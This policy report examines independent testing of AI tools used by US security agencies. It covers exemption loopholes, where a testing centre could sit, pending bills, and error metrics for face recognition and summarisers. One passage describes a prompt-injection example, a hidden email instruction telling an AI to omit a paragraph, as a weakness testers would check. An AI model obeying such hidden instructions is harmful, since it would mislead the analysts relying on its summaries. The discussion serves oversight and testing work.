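Suppose a man abroad tells his cousin in Ohio that he would never send money to a certain group, and the intercept tool's translation drops the word "never". The summary then reports that he will send the money. An analyst who cannot understand the recording has no reason to doubt the summary, and the cousin may come under surveillance without ever learning why. OMB would presume the same tool to be high-impact if an ICE officer used it in an interview. But no public rule now requires even an internal test of this kind when the tool is part of a national security system, so a third-party test would add more here than at the airport. An agency that used the tool only on foreign military radio traffic could argue that testing should be voluntary, if it showed that US persons hardly ever appear in the material.

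An error by the parts forecaster could ground a helicopter or, if mechanics relied on it to decide when to replace parts, cause a crash. Aviation engineers are better placed to test for these errors than a centre concerned with liberty, rights and privacy, even though M-25-21 covers safety as well as rights. The centre would need to test the forecaster if the unit added data on who had done each repair and supervisors began to use the forecasts to discipline mechanics. Most of the mechanics would be US persons, and a wrong forecast could then lead to one of them losing a job.

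### Ways round the threshold

Agencies classify their own systems, and DHS has often used this power to exempt them. Its January inventory listed 51 high-impact uses and another 46 that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact but that DHS officials had decided were not, which exempted nearly half of the 97. For most of the 46, DHS explained that the AI only supported decisions. Some of the explanations may be sound. In a later revision, DHS also exempted a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, on the ground that it works as an advanced search function. M-25-21 requires a written explanation to the agency's chief AI officer and a public summary, and OMB can ask to see the explanation, but the agency does not need outside approval.

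A centre's rule could reverse that default by requiring a test for any system with a listed purpose unless someone outside the agency accepts the reason for exempting it. OMB could decide for civilian systems, and a cleared inspector general for classified ones. The centre should not make the final decision, because a broad reading of the rule would bring it more work and money. But it could examine a random sample of exempt systems each year and report any mistakes. It would need the complete internal inventory to do this, because the public inventories leave some systems out.

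An agency can also split a system into parts that each look harmless. ICE's ELITE tool, supplied by Palantir, helps deportation officers by using generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants. DHS exempted it because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". But officers may go to an address the tool gives them, and if the address is wrong, they may confront the wrong family. M-25-21 makes splitting easier because its requirements apply to the AI function rather than the whole information system.

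An agency can guard against this by starting from the action, tracing every step back to the raw data, and classifying the whole chain as one system. Errors also add up along a chain. Suppose the intercept tool consists of a speech recogniser, a translator and a summariser, and each handles 95 calls in 100 without a serious error. If their errors are independent, only about 86 calls in 100 pass through all three without a serious error (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86). An agency that tested the parts separately could report 95% for each and miss the lower rate for the whole chain.

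Agencies can also avoid a requirement more openly, by waiving it. Under M-25-21, the chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding, in writing, that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Public disclosure was added to the Biden-era process, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Few agencies have used waivers so far. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one in use at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review of a document-search tool. Perhaps reclassifying a system is easier, since it doesn't require yearly renewal.

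DHS has since given itself more discretion through a directive that took effect in September 2026. It allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of the directive's own requirements, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should continue to apply. But Bowman pointed out that the directive does not require waivers to be reviewed by the privacy or civil rights offices, disclosed to Congress or the public, or given an expiry date. If the duty to use a testing centre existed only in such a directive, a single official could waive it, which adds to the case for a statute.

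The statute would still need to allow waivers for emergencies. During a hostage-taking, an agency may need to translate a rare dialect that night. Congress could limit each waiver to one system and 90 days, require notice to the centre and the relevant committees, in classified form if necessary, and have the centre test the system while the agency uses it. Pilots need similar limits. OMB exempts them from the minimum practices if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. It also wants people to be able to opt out where possible, but that does not help someone whose call an agency has intercepted.

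General-purpose models are the hardest case because an agency may approve one for office work and never list its later uses. An officer who pastes 200 visa files into an office assistant and asks which applicants look suspicious is using AI for risk assessment, perhaps without realising it. In April 2026 the Energy Department reclassified two of Microsoft's Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact. That classification may be right for drafting emails, but a tester can learn little from it about other uses.

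The problem is likely to grow. In the memorandum accompanying the 2024 framework, the White House (2024) expected shared systems to replace single-purpose tools for many jobs, and NSPM-11 now directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". M-25-21 also directs agencies to share their models with one another. Bowman warned that one part of DHS will start using a model that another part had reviewed for a different mission.

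A threshold should therefore apply to each use of a model. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) already requires agencies to report every high-impact use individually, but they can report only the uses they know about. An agency could list the permitted uses of each general-purpose model and block the model's access to watchlists and case files unless the list allows it. Privacy staff could then read a sample of the logs every few months to look for unapproved uses. They would have to refer any new use with a listed purpose to the centre, and staff would have to stop using the model that way until the centre had tested it.

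## Choosing who runs the centre and keeping it independent

A national laboratory, an FFRDC or a UARC could run the centre, as the NSCAI suggested, or NIST could run it itself. A 2026 draft bill suggests another candidate, a private company with a government licence to test.

A testing centre can usually stay independent of the company that built a system more easily than of the agency that will use it. It can decline a vendor's money, but most organisations cleared to test secret systems got their clearances by working for a security agency.

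### Five possible hosts

| Host | Who pays | Who can dismiss its leaders | Clearances | Main conflict of interest | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Congress, through the Commerce Department | The president or the commerce secretary | Some staff; a centre would need more | Belongs to the same administration as the agencies | None |
| National laboratory | Mainly the Energy Department | The contractor that runs it | Many staff, with secure buildings | May have built the system, or use one like it | None |
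| FFRDC | Mainly its government sponsor | The organisation that runs it | Common | The sponsor may be the agency under test | Only what its contract grants |
| UARC | A defence sponsor and other clients | The university | Common in its secure units | As for an FFRDC, and it may compete with vendors | Only what its contract grants |
| Licensed private tester | Often the company under test | Its owners | An agency must sponsor them | Needs repeat customers | Only what a statute or contract grants |

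NIST has the fewest conflicts of interest over particular systems, because it neither sells AI to security agencies nor uses it on suspects. It has also long tested companies' face-recognition software. Its new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). A testing centre would likewise need to keep its test data from developers. NIST's weakness is that the president can dismiss its leaders and also directs the agencies whose systems would be tested.

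Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories as FFRDCs, so the FFRDC rules also apply to those 16. The laboratories have large computers and secure buildings, but some build software for security agencies, and all are potential users of AI. With so many laboratories, a centre could usually find one that had no part in a given system, provided somebody keeps a record of who built what.

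A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) has an advantage in dealing with vendors. Federal procurement rules require it to work objectively and without organisational conflicts of interest, and they bar it from competing with companies for ordinary government contracts. They also allow it more access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor would get. A face-recognition company can therefore show an FFRDC its source code with less fear that the FFRDC will use it to develop a rival product.

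A UARC is freer to compete for outside work, so the same company might be warier of it. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security specialises in intelligence, so it seems well suited to testing intelligence tools. But its sponsor is the Pentagon office that oversees defence intelligence, and many of the tools would belong to agencies under that office.

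The template for a licensed private tester comes from a proposal about companies' most advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft under which CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large AI developers. Each developer would have to hire one and give it adequate access to company materials. The auditor would report to CAISI, which could revoke its licence for material failures of independence or obsolete methods.

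Congress could copy the licence for agencies' systems, but it should not let agencies choose their testers the way developers choose their auditors. If three firms hold licences and one writes stricter reports, customers can go to the other two without breaking any rule. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety now rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. A similar body could assign a tester to each agency system and pay for the testing.

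The draft would also make auditors immune from claims for losses that an audited model causes. If Congress extended this immunity to tests of agencies' systems, a traveller who spent a night in detention after a careless test could not sue the tester, and the main penalty for bad work would be the possible loss of a licence.

### How a sponsor's money limits an FFRDC

DHS has sponsored two FFRDCs, one run by the non-profit company MITRE and the other by RAND. Either might have the skills to test Mobile Fortify, and neither built it. But DHS would be paying for a test of its own system.

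Suppose a testing team at such an FFRDC has 40 people and a budget of $16 million, of which DHS provides $12 million. The team finds that an app gives wrong names too often. While editing the report, the team's manager will know that an annoyed DHS official can send the next few projects elsewhere, without complaining or asking for changes, and that 30 of the 40 jobs depend on those projects.

The sponsor can also influence a result before the test begins. Because it agrees the work programme, it can ask for an app to be tested in good light but not on a street at night. The result may be accurate but of little use to an officer. FFRDC rules deal well with the risk that an organisation might profit from selling a product, but they give the sponsor a large say over the work.

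Using an FFRDC that depends on the tested agency has some advantages. The FFRDC knows its sponsor's work, and a sensible sponsor wants honest advice. Their agreement can run for up to five years before a formal review, so one unwelcome report is unlikely to end it. A private auditor who needs a new contract every year has less protection. However, a long agreement protects the FFRDC as a whole better than it protects one small team inside it. The FFRDC is therefore independent of the vendor but only partly independent of the agency.

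The best remedy is for Congress to give the centre its own appropriation through a body whose systems the centre will not test. The appropriation should cover several years, so that the centre is not seeking new funding whenever it publishes unwelcome findings.

If agencies must contribute, the charge should be based on each agency's total budget rather than its number of high-impact systems. A flat fee of, say, $200,000 a year for each high-impact system would cost DHS $10.2 million for the 51 uses it listed in January 2026. DHS could save $2 million by reclassifying ten of them, so the fee would reward the behaviour that a threshold has to prevent. Agencies should owe the budget-based charge before any test begins and should not get it back by withdrawing a system.

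Two further rules would help. The first would cap the share of the host's income that can come from any agency whose systems it tests, say at 20%, counting all of the parent organisation's work for that agency. MITRE and RAND might find that hard to meet, which is a reason to apply the cap before choosing a host. The second would bar the host from development work on a system for some years after testing it. Defence law has a related safeguard for weapons, which prevents contractors who helped develop a system from setting the criteria for its operational evaluation.

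A centre at NIST would also need money to use a national laboratory's computers. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) would generally require NIST to reimburse the Energy Department for laboratory resources used in a new testbed programme. Each test on those computers would then draw on the centre's budget, even if the laboratory had idle machines.

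### A new FFRDC

The government could also create an FFRDC just for this work. If NIST sponsored it and Congress funded it, the centre would have no other clients to please, and its staff would be outside the civil service. Perhaps it could also pay them closer to what AI companies offer.

Procurement rules require the sponsor of a new FFRDC to show that existing organisations cannot meet the need effectively, give public notice, and inform the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The sponsor must also have enough expertise of its own to judge the FFRDC's work. The $1.2 million requested by the NSCAI might pay for about four people, who could supervise that work, but the tests themselves would need a separate and much larger budget.

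The requirement to show a need is harder to meet, because existing organisations already do parts of the job. NIST has sponsored a cybersecurity FFRDC, run by MITRE, since 2014. A walled-off unit there could start sooner than a new organisation, which would have to find a secure building and wait for its staff to get security clearances. But MITRE works for several of the agencies the centre would test, so the unit would breach a strict limit on income from those agencies. A reasonable plan would be to start with such a unit, apply the funding rules from the first day, and set a date for separating it from MITRE.

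### Who can dismiss the director

The leadership changes at CAISI in 2026 show how exposed a testing office inside a department can be. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November the office still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in.

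The White House has meanwhile become more involved in CAISI's daily work. In about April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that critics fear the government could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

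Those arguments concern tests of companies' models. For tests of agencies' systems, a tester's ties to the White House create a more direct conflict of interest, because the White House sets the agencies' priorities. If it wants more deportations, a tester who reports to it may hesitate to find fault with the app that officers use to identify people. President Trump's choice of Jay Clayton as AI coordinator in October raises a similar difficulty, because Clayton is also director of national intelligence and so oversees agencies whose tools a centre would test.

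A statute can preserve a testing office without ensuring that it has enough staff. The Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is probably the closest existing model for a legally protected tester. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons, and its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, roughly half its previous size.

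Congress could give the director of a testing centre a fixed term and require reasons for an early dismissal. Courts may not uphold such limits for a federal official. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Notice rules can also fail to prevent dismissals. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

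The president cannot dismiss the head of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), who works for the company or university that runs it. This is a strong reason to put the testers outside the government. The sponsor can still end the contract, but that takes longer than dismissing an official and is harder to do quietly. A charter could make it harder still by requiring the sponsor to tell Congress in advance and to pay for any tests already under way.

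### Clearances and the right to test

None of the five hosts has an inherent power to compel an agency to hand over a system. Even NIST's face-recognition tests depend on developers who choose to take part. Without a legal right of access, a centre would mostly see the systems agencies are willing to show it.

An agency can use clearances to delay or block a test without openly refusing it. A private company needs a facility clearance to hold classified material, but it cannot apply for one itself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. If the sponsor is the agency being tested, it can delay the test by delaying the paperwork. Even a tester with a top-secret clearance needs separate permission to see certain restricted programmes, and the agency that runs such a programme normally decides who needs to know about it.

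A statute should name a sponsor, other than the tested agency, for the centre's security clearances. It should also give agencies a deadline, perhaps 30 days, to admit a minimum number of testers to a restricted programme. As a precedent, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has a legal right to the Defense Department records needed for the work. Testers would still have to follow the agency's security rules. An intelligence agency with a genuine reason to keep a programme on its own premises could ask testers to test it there, but could not refuse the test.

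An inspector general could supply some of this access before Congress acts, because inspectors general already have a right to their own department's records. The DHS inspector general, for example, could hire a laboratory to test an app and obtain the material the laboratory needs. This would work for single investigations but would be a poor substitute for a centre, because each inspector general covers one department and chooses what to investigate.

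### What CAISI and its partners do now

Any new centre would work alongside a government programme that tests AI companies' models. CAISI runs most of the programme's civilian side. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

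ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The NSCAI allowed $300,000 a person for standards staff. At that rate, CAISI's budget would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computers. An office of this size could not easily add dozens of agency systems to its existing work.

That work depends on agreements with companies. CAISI's predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI can also study models whose safeguards the companies have reduced or removed, Nextgov reported. This lets its testers see what a model can do when it does not refuse. CAISI has also examined DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and found it weaker on accuracy, security and cost. It needed no agreement with the developer because anyone can download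 the model.

CAISI can get specialist knowledge from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which its predecessor set up in November 2024. The task force included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, DHS, and the National Institutes of Health. It covered risks such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and threats to critical infrastructure. A nuclear laboratory can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, which NIST's computer scientists cannot. But several TRAINS members use the systems that an NSCAI centre would examine. DHS can act as a third party when it helps test a company's model, but not when it helps test an app from ICE, which is part of DHS.

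In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. The White House finished the framework, which gives CAISI a role, in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The export controls show that the government can put heavy pressure on a company even under a voluntary scheme, but that pressure does not oblige a government agency to submit its own systems for testing.

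### Testing a model and testing an agency's system

Suppose a company gives CAISI early access to a language model, and a year later an intelligence agency buys a tool that uses the model to summarise intercepted calls. CAISI would have asked what a malicious person could do with the model. One measure is "uplift", or how much better people perform a task, such as breaking into a power company's network, with the model than without it. In November 2026 CAISI asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

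A testing centre would examine what happens to the people whose calls the agency intercepts. It would measure how often a summary reverses what a caller said, and whether this happens more often with poor recordings or certain dialects. A low uplift score does not provide this information.

CAISI and a centre would also test different things. CAISI tests the model weeks before release, sometimes with its safeguards removed to see how it behaves without them. The agency's tool adds a speech recogniser, instructions to the model, a stock of old recordings and an analyst working under time pressure, and most of these do not exist in their final form when CAISI does its work. A centre would have to test the tool with exactly the settings analysts will use, since a changed setting could change the error rate.

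Some of CAISI's skills do carry over. Its staff know how to look for a weakness called prompt injection, and a centre could use their methods on the agency's tool. For example, a person who suspects surveillance might hide an instruction in an email telling any AI that reads it to leave out the second paragraph. CAISI and the centre could also share secure computers, but they should have separate budgets and work lists, because the release of a new model will nearly always seem more urgent than a test of an app that officers have used for a year.

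### The bills before Congress

Several bills in the Congress of 2025 and 2026 would give CAISI a firmer legal basis or build new facilities for testing AI, but none would create what the NSCAI proposed. CAISI's $10 million budget in November also suggests that it had not received any of the larger sums in these bills. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats then take over the majority, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, and the technology group Chamber of Progress hopes this will bring more attention to consumer protection.

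Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced the TEST AI Act in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have NIST and the Energy Department set up testbeds and use them to develop ways of evaluating AI. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the 2023 bill in 2024, but Congress did not enact it, and the 2025 bill went to the same committee. The bill would provide places to run tests, which a centre needs, but an agency could still choose not to submit a questionable system.

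S. 3952, which has sponsors from both parties and went to the Commerce Committee on 26 February 2026, includes a similar testbed programme. The bill would establish CAISI in law within NIST, to work with public information and information that companies volunteer. It would also direct CAISI to produce resources "for Federal agencies to conduct their own evaluations". These would help an office such as ICE's AI team to test better, but the tests would still be internal. The testbeds could use classified facilities at the national laboratories, but their listed priorities are threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and do not include harm to a wrongly identified traveller.

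The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, would have the director of NIST or a designee head CAISI, which might suit someone worried about White House control. The bill went to several House committees on 27 April 2026. Its other parts deal with federal AI standards, agencies' AI officers and GAO reports. Its definition of an AI system would cause trouble in a testing statute because it leaves out everyday commercial software that has AI built in, and gives word processors as an example. If an officer used a word processor's built-in assistant to pick out suspicious visa files, the law might not count that assistant as an AI system.

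The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a replacement text dated 22 June, would create the body closest in form to a testing centre. The centre would sit at NIST, receive $20 million a year, and be able to run classified evaluations and hire up to 15 experts on special pay. Its director could examine "any relevant artificial intelligence system", which might include an agency's, but could not make rules or enforce anything. Agreements with companies would be voluntary. The stated risks concern national and economic security, not wrongful arrest or surveillance. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no protection from dismissal, and the section would expire after five years.

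The draft Great American AI Act offers the most money. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate it. CAISI could also charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses. The audits would cover catastrophic risks from the models of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They would not cover ICE or a small firm that sold it a faulty matching tool.

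Part of that draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Its backers, who include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. The bill provides for independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In late August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Like the draft, the bill regulates developers.

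Amending H.R. 9363 might be the quickest way to carry out the NSCAI's proposal, since the bill already provides for a centre and classified evaluations, and requires consultation with DHS and the intelligence agencies. Congress would have to require agencies to submit high-stakes systems, give the testers a right of access, add harm to US persons as a subject of the tests, and fund the tests separately. It would be better for the centre to commission the tests from an FFRDC or laboratory than to run them itself, so that the people who measure an agency's errors do not work for the administration that the agency serves.

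## Choosing what to measure and how many trials to run

Before testing a system, the centre's testers need to decide which errors to count and how many trials to run. A single accuracy figure is of little help. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the best algorithms find the correct entry in a database of 12 million people in 99.9% of searches with a clear photograph, but that figure covers only people who are in the database. Nearly everyone who passes an airport camera is not on the watchlist, and the error rate that matters to them is how often the system wrongly matches them to someone who is.

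### Four basic measures

Face-recognition software compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alert when a score reaches it. A tester who knows who is really on the watchlist can then calculate four figures:

1. False positive rate = people not on the list who set off an alert ÷ all people checked who are not on the list
2. False negative rate = people on the list whom the system misses ÷ all people checked who are on the list
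3. Share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts ÷ all alerts
4. Ratio between groups = an error rate in one group ÷ the same error rate in another

The two error rates need separate trials because they concern different people. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes a procedure in which the tester builds a database of photographs, then runs one set of searches for people who are not in it and another for people who are. A search for an absent person is a false positive if any entry scores at or above the threshold, and a search for someone who is present is a false negative if the correct entry scores below it.

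Under these rules, if a search for someone who is in the database returns only a stranger's name, it counts as a false negative, although it may cause the same harm as a false positive. A centre should report such cases separately.

Some police systems have no threshold and always return, say, the 50 most similar faces for an officer to examine. The software's false positive rate is then 100%, because every search for someone who isn't in the database produces candidates (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). The useful measure is how often the officer and the software together pick the wrong person.

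### A watchlist with ten travellers

Suppose a million travellers pass an airport camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system detects 95% of listed people and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 and raises about 1,000 false alerts (999,990 × 0.001), so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct (9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.94%).

Even if the system caught all ten, the share of correct alerts would rise only to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth would raise the share to about 9%. For half the alerts to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one traveller in 105,000.

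The share of correct alerts also depends on how many listed people turn up, which a laboratory cannot measure. If 1,000 of the million travellers were on the list, nearly half the alerts would be correct with the same software. A centre should measure the two error rates, then calculate the share of correct alerts for a range of plausible numbers of listed travellers. The officers need to see the result. A thousand false alerts may be acceptable if each delays a traveller by two minutes, but not if officers treat every alert as grounds for detention.

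Now suppose a tenth of the travellers belong to a group with a false positive rate of 1%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 0.1%. The 100,000 people in the group receive about 1,000 false alerts, and the other 900,000 receive about 900. The group therefore receives about 53% of all false alerts (1,000 ÷ 1,900). The overall false positive rate of 0.19% does not show this difference.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. For software that compares a photograph with every entry in turn, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives this formula:

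False positive rate of a search = 1 − (1 − m)^N

Suppose m is the probability that the software wrongly matches two different people, and N is the number of people in the database. When N × m is small, it is close to the probability that a search for someone not in the database produces a false match. Grother's example is a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software for which m is one in a million. About one innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alert, so 10,000 such visitors a day produce about five false alerts.

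By the same formula, even if m were one in a billion, a search of a database the size of Mobile Fortify's (1.2 billion images) would return a false match about 70% of the time when the person was not in it. The app's real rate may be far lower, because some algorithms adjust their scores to keep the rate steady as a database grows. But testers can't assume that, so they should use a database as large as the agency's.

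### Moving the alert threshold

Two photographs of one man taken 15 years apart may look less alike than photographs of two sisters. If the threshold is low enough for the software to match the man to his old picture, it will also match the sisters to each other. If the operator raises the threshold enough to separate the sisters, the software will miss the man. The operator can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, but needs better software or photographs to reduce both.

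The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how steep this exchange can be. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that British police use to search their national database. It took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 police images. These are the results at five thresholds:

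| Threshold | False negative rate | False positive rate, everyone | False positive rate, Black people | False positive rate, white people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 11.6% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as missing only 0.2% of people, or as raising no false alerts at all, but not both at the same threshold. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights notes that the user sets the threshold and often varies it with the purpose. A centre should therefore test the agency's own threshold and a few on either side, in case the agency changes it. A score of 0.9 is not a 90% probability of a match, and a threshold of 0.9 may be much stricter or looser in another company's product.

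### NIST's findings on demographic differences

For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, images from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and images of travellers at the border. The researchers compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth, holding each algorithm's threshold fixed. They criticised earlier studies that reported only false negatives or adjusted the threshold for each group, because both practices hide differences in false positives.

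In face recognition, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good application photographs, false positives were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces. In mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software* (Price, 2019) reports elevated rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million mugshots.

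The pattern was not universal. In a few search algorithms, the researchers could detect no difference in false positives between groups. They did not investigate causes, and they used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet. (The Gender Shades study, which people often cite alongside this one, tested software that guesses a person's sex, not software that identifies people.)

In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association replied for the industry that error rates in one-to-one comparisons were generally below 1%, and many below 0.5%. This is a fair point about a gate that compares a traveller with one passport, but a weak one about watchlists, where an error rate of 0.1% can be enough to make 99 in 100 alerts wrong.

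More recent results show that large differences persist in some products. Grother describes an algorithm from March 2023 that wrongly matches two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. It wrongly matches two Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72 comparisons, more than 200 times as often.

NIST also publishes a comparison of search algorithms, and updated its explanatory notes in December 2025. The test uses about 858,000 search photographs and a database of some 350,000 people, divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth. The notes include examples of false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women. An agency can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing different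 software.

These ratios may partly reflect the number of people from each group in the database, which holds about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If nearly all false matches are between women from the same region, and the rate grows in proportion to their number in the database, then adjusting for those numbers reduces the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African one from 19 to about 50. The software may therefore be nearly as bad at telling West African women apart as it is with East Asian women, even though the unadjusted ratio for West African women is much lower. A centre should test with a database that has the same make-up as the agency's.

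The remedies for the two errors also differ. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false negatives depend strongly on photography. Poor lighting can hide detail in dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph tall people at a bad angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, perhaps because the developer trained the software on too few faces from one group. An airport could reduce false negatives with better lighting, but a group's high false positive rate would probably remain until the agency raised the threshold or changed the software.

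### Why fairness measures conflict

In the British results in the table, raising the threshold moved two reasonable measures of disparity in opposite directions. At a threshold of 0.70, the false positive rate was 51.0% for Black people and 11.6% for white people, a ratio of about 4 and a gap of 39 percentage points. At 0.80, the ratio was nearly 140, but the gap was only 5.5 points. The higher threshold eliminated most of the false matches for Black people, even though the ratio rose sharply. The ratio of 140 is also unreliable, because the white rate was only 0.04%, with a standard error just as large.

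At a threshold of 0.90 nobody had a false match, so the software treated all groups equally by that measure. But it missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people. Whether that is unfair depends on the use. A miss at a boarding gate delays an innocent passenger, whereas a miss in a criminal investigation may benefit the person the police are looking for.

Equal error rates also conflict with equally reliable alerts when a larger share of one group is on the watchlist, and this conflict would remain with better software. Suppose two groups each have 500,000 travellers, with nine people on the watchlist in the first group and one in the second. If the system detects 95% of listed people and has a 0.1% false positive rate in both groups, about 1.7% of alerts are correct in the first group and 0.2% in the second. To make alerts equally reliable for both groups, the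 agency would have to accept different error rates. The groups' shares of the watchlist may reflect whom the agency investigated in the past, so a centre should not treat them as a measure of who is dangerous.

Setting a separate threshold for each group could even out the false positive rates. But the system would first have to infer each traveller's race or sex, which would introduce new errors and might well be unlawful.

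Testers must also decide whose errors to count. A false match affects both the person in front of the camera and the person whose name comes up. The National Physical Laboratory calculated which groups the police software would most often return as the closest wrong match at a threshold of 0.70. If officers searched equally for all six groups, Black women would make up 37% of these matches and white men 4%. If searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, the shares would be 9% and 29%. Whom officers search for can therefore matter more than the software. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) also lists search volume among the factors that determine how many false positives a group receives.

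Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups would be tolerable in any biometric application. A centre should not decide that alone, but it could ask the agency or Congress to set a maximum error rate for the worst-affected group before the test. It could then publish the false positive and false negative rates for every group, with the raw counts. A limit on the worst group's rate is better than a limit on the ratio between groups' rates, because an agency could meet a ratio limit by raising the error rates of the other groups.

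### Measures for tools that summarise or search records

Language models produce sentences, so testers first have to define what counts as an error. The most obvious error is an invented fact, such as a criminal conviction that appears nowhere in a person's file. Testers can split each summary into separate claims, have two reviewers check every claim against the records, and count the unsupported ones.

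The error rate depends on whether testers count claims or summaries. Suppose 200 summaries contain 3,000 claims, of which 30 are invented, each in a different summary. The error rate is 1% per claim but 15% per summary. If each summary concerns one person, the per-summary rate is closer to the risk that person faces. A summary that leaves out an alibi can do as much harm as one that invents a crime, so testers should also count important omissions.

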